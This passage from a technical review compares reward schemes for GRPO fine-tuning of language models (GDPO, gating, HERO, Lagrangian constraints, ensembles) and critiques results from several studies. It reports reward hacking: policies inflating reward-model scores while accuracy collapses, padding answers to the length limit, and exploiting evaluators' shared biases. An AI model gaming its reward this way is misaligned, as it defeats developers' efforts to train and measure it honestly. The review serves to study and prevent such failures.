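| Rollout | Correct | Cosine | GRPO on the sum, equal weights | Separate, equal weights | Separate, similarity weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.82 | +0.98 | −0.34 | +0.66 |
| B | Yes | 0.84 | +1.02 | +0.55 | +0.89 |
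| C | No | 0.86 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −0.89 |
| D | No | 0.88 | −0.98 | +0.34 | −0.66 |

With equal weights, the update discourages a correct answer and encourages a wrong one because their cosines differ by 0.06. A plain sum with the same weights would have ranked all four rollouts sensibly. Giving a global score equal influence by default is therefore risky when small differences in that score may be noise.

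The GDPO experiments don't test this risk because they combine only specialist rewards. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO on the summed rewards. *MO-GRPO* is closer to combining global and specialist scores, because its BLEURT reward compares each translation with a reference. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models' translations against the starting model's in five pairings of policy and target language. In every pairing, the win rate was higher with separate normalisation than with GRPO on the summed rewards, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

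Dropping the division by the standard deviation, which seems a simpler way to preserve the weights, failed badly in the tool-calling experiment. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's, and no response had the correct format. The tied-group effect may explain this. Under ordinary GRPO, the policy could learn the format at full strength from groups that tied on correctness. Without the division, those groups produced only small updates, because the format reward ran from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3.

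Other developers have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent.

### Letting similarity count only for correct answers

A gate removes the inversion altogether. For the weights in the opening example, the rule becomes

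R = c · (1 + 2s)

With the gate, the correct answer with a similarity of 0.3 still gets 1.6, but the wrong one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0. Jia and colleagues' Groupwise Ranking Reward uses this kind of gate with a ranking instead of similarity. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect on the update. If every answer is correct, the gate changes nothing, and under GRPO the global score again determines the whole update.

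Liu and colleagues compared gating a reward with changing its weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly, and the policy learned to do it within about 100 steps, partly by sacrificing accuracy. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

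The tied-group effect can't be the whole reason, because the weights also had little effect under GDPO, where they don't cancel. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a policy tends to maximise the easier reward whatever its weight. Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better:

| Length reward | GRPO: accuracy on AIME | GRPO: overlong | GDPO: accuracy on AIME | GDPO: overlong |
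|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Paid only if also correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The starting model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its responses over the limit. Only GDPO with a gate improved on that accuracy. AIME has just 30 problems, but GDPO with a gate also matched or beat ungated GDPO on three of the four other tests. Changing the length weight had more predictable effects with the gate in place.

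Embedding similarity may also be an "easy" reward, since a policy can move closer to the reference's topic and style without solving the problem. This is a reason to reward similarity only when the answer is correct, instead of searching for the right weight to give it.

### Grading wrong answers as well

A gate depends on the accuracy of its verifier. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check, for example because they can be written in several valid forms. The verifiers accepted almost no wrong answers, but they recognised only 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct ones. A gate would give the remaining correct answers no credit, however good their reasoning. A mathematics reward model with a low threshold recognised 91.7% of the correct answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong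 ones.

Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses the reward model on both sides of the verifier's decision while keeping the two sides apart. It separates a group into accepted and rejected answers and rescales the reward model's scores within each class, so that the lowest becomes p = 0 and the highest p = 1. The rewards are then

R = −α + 2αp for rejected answers

R = 1 − β + 2βp for accepted answers

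With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the reward model gives two accepted answers 3 and 7, and two rejected ones 2 and 9:

| Verifier | Reward model | Unweighted sum | HERO reward | GRPO advantage with HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 7 | 8 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Accepts | 3 | 4 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Rejects | 9 | 9 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
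| Rejects | 2 | 2 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The sum ranks a rejected answer first, which HERO's ranges prevent. But the ranges limit the reward model's influence only in groups with both accepted and rejected answers. If the verifier rejects all four answers, GRPO scales the rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 up to full-size advantages, and α cancels just as a weight does. Tao and colleagues consider this a benefit, since the policy would otherwise learn nothing from such groups.

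They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, after a short round of fine-tuning on examples, on 2,000 problems that were either easy or hard to check. These are average accuracies, with GPT-4o comparing answers with the correct ones on the hard-to-check tests:

| Reward | Easy training, easy tests | Easy training, hard tests | Hard training, easy tests | Hard training, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
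| Verifier | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Plain weighted sums of the two scores did about as well as the verifier alone, or slightly worse. With verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easy tests, and between 60.2% and 61.4% on one of the hard tests, a set of 250 problems. On that hard test, the verifier alone scored 61.0% and HERO scored 73.2%.

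Most of HERO's gain on the easy tests, and more than half on that hard test, came from grading the answers that the verifier had rejected. When Tao and colleagues graded only those answers and gave every accepted answer the same reward, the policy scored 61.4% and 68.4%. This is evidence against a strict gate when the verifier rejects many correct answers. It doesn't show whether a strict gate is worse when the verifier is reliable, since a group of rejected answers then contains only wrong ones.

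HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor between 0.4 and 3, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on the hard one. This is puzzling because such a factor cancels out of standard GRPO advantages. Either their software applied the factor in a way that normalisation doesn't cancel, or the gain was due to chance. The 3.8-point gain on the hard test amounts to about ten problems.

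Relying on a reward model in all-rejected groups is risky because the policy can learn to score higher while becoming less accurate. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to nearly zero. HERO's reported results show no such collapse, perhaps because the mixed groups kept steering the policy towards answers that the verifier accepted.

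### Constraints instead of weights

Weights fix the rate of exchange between two rewards in advance. A constraint sets a target for one of them and adjusts its weight during training. A developer might ask for the highest similarity compatible with an average correctness of at least 90%. The usual approach, the Lagrangian method, gives correctness a variable weight λ, called a multiplier, and updates it as training goes on:

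λ ← max(0, λ + η · (0.90 − average correctness))

With a step size η of 0.5, λ rises by 0.1 when correctness is 70% and falls by 0.025 when it is 95%. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form, which uses fixed weights for goals that developers are willing to trade off and learned multipliers for those that must reach a target.

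In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to rewards that combine several reward models. Each component is useful only up to a threshold, after which raising it makes the text worse. They found that the thresholds depend on how the components correlate, so testing each reward model separately could give the wrong thresholds. Their method uses multipliers to keep each component within its useful range. For an embedding reward, this would mean aiming for moderate similarity to the reference instead of the highest possible.

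The method still requires finding the thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which re-implemented the method with one reward model, found them by training policies without a drift penalty and plotting their reward against the score from a "gold" model. This requires a more trustworthy evaluator than the one being constrained. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a way to search for the thresholds within a single run. The re-implementation also had to change how it limited the multipliers, because the original formula kept them high for too long after the policy had met its targets.

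Safe RLHF uses the same approach to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping average harm below a limit. Unlike a gate, which applies to each response, a limit on an average lets a policy fail consistently on one kind of problem. For example, a policy that solves every easy problem and fails every hard one meets a 90% correctness target if 90% of the problems are easy.

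*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects instead that the mathematical guarantee covers only the average of the policies produced during training, and developers can't usefully average the weights of a large model. It replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while expected harm exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* keeps the multipliers and seeks a guarantee for the final policy.

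Neither change affects the problem of tied groups. A multiplier is still a weight, so if a developer adds the weighted rewards and then applies GRPO, the multiplier cancels whenever all the rollouts in a group are equally correct.

### Do more evaluators make a reward safer?

Averaging several evaluators helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If n evaluators each have errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

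σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each evaluator's error has standard deviation σ, averaging five evaluators with independent errors reduces it to 0.45σ. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, averaging five reduces it only to 0.92σ, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 0.89σ. Even these higher figures understate the error during training, because the policy moves towards responses that the evaluators overrate together.

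Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models. They pretrained the same language model five times from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

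One study used the largest of its candidate reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then measured how often a still larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one from the same policy. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% when scores were averaged across five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% when the five were pretrained separately. Ensembles also reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning, and separate pretraining again helped most.

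The way an ensemble combines its scores also matters, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero and two reward models can differ by a constant on every response to a prompt. If the ensemble takes the mean, the constant cancels out of the GRPO advantage, but it can change which model supplies the median or the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their reward models to keep the scores in each pair centred near zero.

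No averaging method removed the errors that all five reward models shared. A policy trained to be helpful came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries without numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In each case, training with a single reward model led to the same behaviour as training with the ensemble.

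*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion about ensembles. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models make errors in the same direction, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

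Later work has looked for ensembles that need less computation, but these make shared errors harder to avoid. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several small scoring layers share one large model, and others that average the weights of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a model gives up some of the most useful diversity.

By this standard, a verifier and an encoder are a better pair than two reward models trained on the same preferences. The verifier fails on unusual formats and bad reasoning, and the encoder fails on numbers and negation. Two evaluators that look different can still share a source of error. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to please the user, with a reward made of five weighted terms. Several terms close loopholes that the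 others leave open. For example, a vague answer can score moderately well on resisting pressure and following the evidence, so another term penalises hedging.

But all five terms depend on the same small model, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. If its estimates are wrong for a certain kind of sentence, all five terms can be wrong at once. On factual questions, the terms for correctness and for fidelity to the evidence have the same formula, so they act as one term with a larger weight. Mohsin and colleagues' own measures of sycophancy use the same kind of estimate, so their results on an outside benchmark are more informative. On that benchmark, training reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points.

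## Which reward trains the better model when they are compared?

Three studies from 2025 compared policies trained on embedding similarity with policies trained on another reward that scores whole responses, and their results differed. In one, a reward model trained on comparisons beat BERTScore when GPT-4 graded the responses but lost to it when people did. In another, embedding similarity beat a language-model judge. In the third, similarity was slightly ahead of a ranker until the developers added a fourth specialist, after which the ranker was ahead.

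### One reward at a time

Li and colleagues, who developed PrefBERT, trained each policy on a single global score with no specialist checks. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using about 29,500 open-ended prompts and four rollouts per prompt. The prompts and reference answers came from ELI5, Alpaca and LongForm. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. An older OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca. LongForm pairs each existing document with an instruction that a language model wrote to fit it.

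The four rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and GRM, a 3-billion-parameter scalar reward model (unrelated to the translation ranker GRRM). GRM is the ranker in this comparison because it was trained on 80,000 examples of preferred and rejected responses, and it scores responses without a reference answer. BERTScore is the embedding-similarity reward. PrefBERT has features of both, since it predicts a quality rating but also uses the reference. As a baseline, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the reference answers without reinforcement learning.

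GPT-4 rated the responses to 3,346 test prompts from 1 to 5, with the reference answer in view. For the 3B models, four of the study's authors also rated responses to 150 prompts without seeing which model had written which:

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, GPT-4 rating | 3B, human rating | 3B, words per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
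| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated policies trained with the ranker above those trained with BERTScore, by 1.32 points at the smaller size and 0.50 at the larger. But human raters scored the 3B BERTScore policy higher than the 3B ranker policy, by 0.68.

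Length probably explains most of the reversal. By step 60, the GRM policy was already writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. That limit is 600 to 800 English words by Sentence Transformers' estimate, so the average response of 710 words nearly filled it, and some responses probably stopped mid-sentence. The raters found the policy's responses both wordy and incomplete. GRM's reward levelled off near 0.6 once the policy reached the limit, so the responses might well have kept growing with a higher one.

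GPT-4 did not detect the problem, although its instructions listed conciseness among the criteria and called for harsh grading. Both the reward and GPT-4 overrated long answers, so GPT-4 gave high scores to a policy that had exploited the reward. Without the human ratings, the GRM policy would have appeared to be the best 3B policy in the study.

### How much weight the human ratings can bear

The raters were testing their own method, so they had an interest in the outcome. Hiding the models' names was only a partial safeguard, because an answer's formatting or a length of 710 words can reveal which model wrote it. About 81% of the PrefBERT policy's responses contained headings, lists or similar markup, compared with 67% for the GRM policy and 29% for the untrained model.

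Some of the reported averages are also impossible. The PrefBERT policy's human ratings were 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three collections, but its overall rating is given as 3.36, which is lower than all three. Similarly, 60%, 55% and 55% of its responses were rated 4 or higher, but the overall share is given as 51%. Weighting the collections equally would give an overall rating of 3.55, so the reported figure may understate PrefBERT's advantage.

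The study also reports human win rates for seven models, calculated with the Bradley–Terry model so that they add up to 100%. The win rates are much closer together than the ratings. The PrefBERT policy has 17.4%, the ROUGE-L policy 17.1%, the BERTScore policy 16.4%, the GRM policy 14.8% and the untrained 3B model 12.6%. The GRM policy beats the model it started from overall, but is behind it on each of the three collections. Li and colleagues write that the GRM policy came second to last, which matches the figures for the separate collections but not the overall figure.

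If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two averages of 150 ratings has a standard error of about 0.12. The GRM policy scored 0.66 below the untrained model, more than five times that error, so the human ratings are good evidence that training on GRM made the 3B model worse. They don't show that training on BERTScore made it better, because the BERTScore policy's gain of 0.02 is much smaller than the standard error. The PrefBERT policy's reported gain of 0.15 could also be due to chance.

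It is also unclear how much the ratings reflect factual accuracy. In one of the study's examples, the question is who a certain person is. The untrained 3B model described him as an actor in Malayalam films, the 72-billion-parameter model that supplied the reference answer said he worked in Kannada films, and the PrefBERT policy described him as the founder of an online furniture business. These accounts contradict one another, but the commentary praises the PrefBERT policy's answer for its depth and context and doesn't discuss whether it is true.

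### Why BERTScore hurt the smaller model

Nobody rated the 1.5B policies except GPT-4, but its ratings show where the BERTScore policy lost ground:

| Training of the 1.5B model | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 2.26 | 3.44 |
| BERTScore | 2.34 | 1.86 | 3.05 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.18 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
| PrefBERT | 4.10 | 2.96 | 3.89 |

Training with BERTScore as the reward lowered the score by 1.27 points on ELI5 and by about 0.4 on each of the other datasets. ELI5's references are casual forum answers, and Li and colleagues suspect that many of them are poor or wrong. Fine-tuning on those references lowered the score by a similar amount, so the simplest explanation is that the policy got worse because its answers became more like the references.

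PrefBERT used the same references and improved the ELI5 rating by half a point. Unlike a similarity measure, a scorer trained on quality ratings can learn to reward a response for being better than the reference, at least when good answers have recognisable features such as clear organisation.

This explanation fits the 3B model less well, because training it on BERTScore lowered GPT-4's rating by only about 0.1 on every collection, including ELI5. Li and colleagues suggest that the older measures gave too weak a signal, because the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. But a rise of 0.25 is not obviously small for BERTScore, and because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, a narrow range alone wouldn't weaken the updates. It seems more likely that the differences in score had little to do with quality, so training on them didn't make the 3B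 policy much better or worse.

### Similarity with an answer check beside it

Pappone and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in one respect, because they kept the specialist rewards the same and changed only the global score. They began with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model already adapted to Italian. They trained it further on about 4 million tokens of textbooks, fine-tuned it on entrance-exam questions with tutors' explanations, and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six rollouts per prompt.

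Each rollout could earn 1 point for the correct answer, 1 point for putting the explanation and answer in the right tags, and a reward for writing out some reasoning first. The fourth reward was the corrected cosine similarity to the tutor's explanation. In other runs, Pappone and colleagues replaced the similarity reward with ROUGE-L or a language-model judge, or kept it and added ROUGE-L.

Three language models then compared the policies' explanations in pairs, on questions about logic, mathematics and physics. Pappone and colleagues turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Elo follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model but stretches the scale:

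P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

Here E_A and E_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. The last column below applies this formula to the reported ratings:

| Training | Elo | Expected win rate of the similarity policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554.4 | – |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 52% |
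| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 57% |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 | 57% |
| Textbooks and fine-tuning | 1484.7 | 60% |
| GRPO with a language-model judge | 1480.6 | 60% |
| None of these | 1466.8 | 62% |

Embedding similarity wins, but by moderate margins. The 52% in the second row is close to a draw, so it is weak support for the conclusion that adding ROUGE-L is counter-productive.

The choice of global score made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 58.1% with similarity and 58.0% with either ROUGE-L or the judge. The original model scored 46.5%. All three policies received the same reward for a correct answer, so this result is consistent with the specialist check improving the answers and the global score affecting only the explanations. Textbook training and fine-tuning had already raised accuracy before reinforcement learning, so not all of the gain came from GRPO.

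The judge's poor result is the most surprising. Graders rated the explanations slightly worse after 1,000 steps of GRPO with this reward than after textbooks and fine-tuning without GRPO. This result shouldn't be counted against rankers, because Pappone and colleagues don't say which model acted as the judge or whether it compared responses at all. They describe such judges in general as producing numerical or probabilistic scores, which suggests that theirs scored each explanation separately. In the *ArenaRL* experiments on travel planning, a pointwise judge also failed to improve the policy, but the same judge model improved it a great deal when it compared responses in pairs.

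The judge's scores may also have had less influence than the cosine similarity. Pappone and colleagues don't report how much those scores varied, and in an unweighted sum, a reward that varies little has little effect except in groups where all the other rewards are tied.

Another weakness is that no people rated the explanations, only three language models, two from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. Using three reduces the risk that one model's bias decided the result, but it wouldn't remove a bias toward longer answers that all three shared, and the study doesn't report the explanations' lengths. OnePix Academy, the company that commissioned the research to improve its own product, also supplied the textbooks.

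### What Collaborative Reward Modeling combines

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the term "global evaluators", are the only ones of the three groups to have set a ranker and embedding similarity beside a team of specialists. They call their framework Collaborative Reward Modeling, and its specialists are four "agents":

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Data Analyzer | Watches the statistics of the rewards for signs of instability or collapse |
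| Data Optimizer | Scores the efficiency and diversity of rollouts, and penalises redundant reasoning |
| Quality Assessor | Judges accuracy, factual consistency and coherence, including in intermediate steps |
| Data Synthesizer | Adds altered examples and outside knowledge |

Only the Quality Assessor is clearly a specialist evaluator, in that it reads a response and judges whether it is sound. The Data Analyzer monitors training, and the Data Synthesizer mainly supplies material for other rewards.

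The paper first defines the total reward as

R = F(α · R_ranker + β · R_similarity + Σ λᵢ · Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the score from agent i, the Greek letters are weights, and F is a central aggregator that turns everything into one number. When it comes to the details, the formula changes:

R_collab = α · R_acc + β · R_sim + γ · R_fmt + δ · R_step − η · R_rep

These terms stand for a correct answer, similarity to the reference, correct format, organised steps and repetition. A symbolic mathematics program checks the answer, and the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 measures the similarity. With every weight set to 1, a correct and correctly formatted solution with a similarity of 0.8, a score of 0.5 for its steps and a repetition score of 0.2 would get 1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 3.1. The aggregator then combines this sum with "enhanced" rewards, such as correctness of individual steps and agreement among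 agents.

The second formula omits the ranker. Yang and colleagues don't say what model it was, what comparisons it was trained on or how its rankings were converted into rewards. The symbol α, which weighted the ranker in the first formula, now weights the accuracy reward. The second formula also omits the agents' own scores, so it isn't clear which terms change when a developer adds the Quality Assessor. Yang and colleagues give no values for the weights and describe F only as a non-linear operator, so nobody could reproduce the final reward from the paper.

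The paper's descriptions of the training algorithm are also inconsistent. The method section describes a reward-predicting network like PPO's, along with generalized advantage estimation, which uses the network's predictions to calculate advantages. But according to the experiments section, all runs used GRPO, which has no such network.

### Testing the framework's claims

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 3,800 mathematics problems. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, on a second mathematics test, and on four categories of RewardBench. These are the results for the two mathematics tests and for RewardBench's reasoning category:

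| Training | GSM8K | Math | RewardBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.139 | 0.598 |
| Plain GRPO | 19.64% | 0.149 | 0.659 |
| Two agents and ranker | 22.16% | 0.136 | 0.423 |
| Two agents and similarity | 22.33% | 0.131 | 0.567 |
| Three agents and ranker | 22.87% | 0.143 | 0.398 |
| Three agents and similarity | 23.15% | 0.141 | 0.637 |
| Four agents and ranker | 29.87% | 0.192 | 0.610 |
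| Four agents and similarity | 27.60% | 0.152 | 0.578 |

The two-agent runs used the Data Analyzer and Data Optimizer. The three-agent runs added the Quality Assessor, and the four-agent runs added the Data Synthesizer.

The row labels changed between versions 1 and 4 of the paper, and the "plain GRPO" row is labelled MARM, another name for the collaborative method, in the latest version. But the row's six scores are identical under the headings for two, three and four agents. Runs that used the agents would be unlikely to give the same scores each time, so the row is most likely a single run without them.

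Yang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the ranker consistently outperformed the other variants. Across six tests and three team sizes, the two global scores, the ranker and embedding similarity, each led in nine of the 18 comparisons. The ranker did better in five of the six tests with four agents, but in only four of the 12 comparisons with smaller teams. On GSM8K, similarity was ahead with both two and three agents.

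Most of the GSM8K gaps between the ranker and similarity rewards are tiny. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so similarity leads by about two problems with two agents and four problems with three agents. With four agents, the ranker leads by 30 problems, or about 1.3 standard errors. Another training run might reverse any of these results, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

The gain over plain GRPO is larger. The policy trained with four agents and the ranker solved 135 more GSM8K problems than the plain GRPO policy, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test problems. No run used the agents without a global score, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the agents, the global score, or both together.

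Much of the gain from larger teams appears to come from the Data Synthesizer. Adding the Quality Assessor, the agent that judges reasoning, raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.7 points with the ranker reward and 0.8 with the similarity reward. Adding the Data Synthesizer raised it by 7.0 and 4.5 points, respectively. If that agent works as described, it contributed partly by supplying new training material, so the improvement may be due more to the data than to which agents evaluate the responses.

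The gains also don't extend to the other tests. On the second mathematics test, the four policies with two or three agents all scored below plain GRPO. In RewardBench's reasoning category, all six collaborative policies scored below plain GRPO, and four scored below the untrained model. The three-agent ranker policy scored 0.398, compared with 0.659 for plain GRPO. The paper's discussion nevertheless reports improvements in this category, citing ranker scores of 0.639, 0.689 and 0.690, none of which appear in the results table. The discussion also gives the four-agent ranker a GSM8K score of 27.60%, which the table lists for the similarity reward.

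A low RewardBench score doesn't necessarily mean that a policy reasons badly. The original RewardBench tests how well a model recognises the better of two responses, which is a different skill from writing one. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they applied it to a policy, and they also use its name for their own benchmark and training suite. In the chat category, every model scored between 0.179 and 0.199. If these figures are accuracies on pairs, where guessing would score 0.5, all the models chose the worse response about four times in five. That would be strange for any model and suggests a fault in the scoring.

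### The missing half of the baseline

The untrained model scored 0.08% on GSM8K, or one correct answer out of 1,319. Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed the model, reports 49.6% for it on the same benchmark. The two evaluations probably used different prompts, but changing the prompt shouldn't reduce a model from solving half the problems to solving one if its answers are left intact.

The untrained half-billion-parameter model most likely scored only 0.08% because of how its answers were extracted. Yang and colleagues used a system prompt instructing the model to put its reasoning and final answer inside particular tags. If the scoring program accepted only tagged answers, it would have rejected almost everything the model wrote before training, including correct solutions. Much of the rise from 0.08% to 19.64% would then come from learning to use the tags.

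The same effect could distort the comparison between the ranker and similarity rewards. If tag use and correctness were unrelated, a policy that solved half the problems would score 30% if it used the tags in 60% of its responses, and 27.5% if it used them in 55%. These invented figures are close to the two four-agent results. The paper doesn't report how often each policy followed the format, so we can't tell whether the ranker's policy was better at mathematics or only at formatting.

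Even the best policy in the study scored about 20 points below Qwen's reported score for the model before this training. On the second mathematics test, the untrained model scored 13.9%, while Qwen reports 34.4% on the MATH benchmark, which may be the same test. Because of this gap, the experiment can't show whether the model learned any new mathematics from training with either global score. The gap doesn't prove that training made the model worse, since the prompts differed.

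Four of the GSM8K figures, those for the policies trained with two and three agents, don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,319, although the figures for the untrained model, plain GRPO and the two four-agent policies do. For example, 292 correct answers would be 22.14% and 293 would be 22.21%, so no number of correct answers gives 22.16%. Yang and colleagues may have averaged several evaluations or used a different selection of problems for those four policies, so the jump from three agents to four may partly reflect a change in how they measured accuracy.

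In these runs, "ranker" and "similarity" may be two ways to merge the agents' scores rather than evaluators. The discussion calls them aggregation strategies and refers to "embedding-based fusion". On that reading, the experiment compares two versions of F and provides no evidence about ranking responses or comparing them with a reference.

### Why the results disagree

The studies use similar names for quite different rewards:

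| | Li and colleagues | Pappone and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity reward | BERTScore | Cosine, corrected for generic text | Plain cosine |
| Alternative | Scalar reward model | Unspecified language-model judge | Unspecified ranker |
| References | Forum answers, model-written answers, documents | Tutors' explanations | Reference solutions to mathematics problems |
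| Specialist rewards | None | Answer, tags, presence of reasoning | Answer, format, steps, repetition |
| Grader | GPT-4 and four authors | Three language models | Answer checks and RewardBench |

Changing only the grader can reverse which reward looks better. Li and colleagues' 3B policies show this most clearly, because the same BERTScore and GRM policies changed order when the grader changed. The human ratings covered a smaller sample of prompts, but a swing of more than a point is too large for sampling to explain. The other two studies had no human graders, so part of the disagreement between studies may come from grading rather than training.

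Answer checks have a limitation too, because they score only the final answer. A policy that wrote 700 words about every GSM8K problem would lose no points as long as it reached the right number. Yang and colleagues' tests therefore would not have shown whether their ranker encouraged the kind of padding that human readers disliked in the GRM policy's responses.

The reference answers matter most for the similarity rewards. An exam question has one correct answer and usually a standard way to explain it, so an explanation that resembles a good tutor's is probably good too. An open question on Reddit has many good answers, and the reference may not be one of them. This would explain why similarity did well in the Italian study and why BERTScore did the most damage on ELI5. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because Pappone and colleagues also used a newer encoder, a larger policy and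 a correction that reduces the reward for generic text, any of which could have helped.

Specialist rewards limit how badly a global score can go wrong. In the Italian study, an explanation that resembled the tutor's but ended in the wrong answer lost a full point. In Li and colleagues' study, only the 1,024-token limit and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model restrained the GRM policy, and its responses reached the limit. A specialist length penalty might have prevented this. If so, the ranker's poor results with human readers reflect the lack of such a penalty as much as a flaw in ranking. Yang and colleagues list a reward that adjusts the credit for a correct answer according to length, but it is missing from their formula and they don't report response lengths.

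The starting model probably matters as well. Training on BERTScore lowered the 1.5B model's GPT-4 rating by 0.74 points but the 3B model's by only 0.10, with the same prompts, references and number of rollouts. Only one run was reported at each size, so it is hard to say whether the larger model was more robust or the smaller one's run was unlucky. Yang and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model apparently failed to produce readable answers in the required format. A model like that can improve so much from the format reward that the choice of global score may make little difference.
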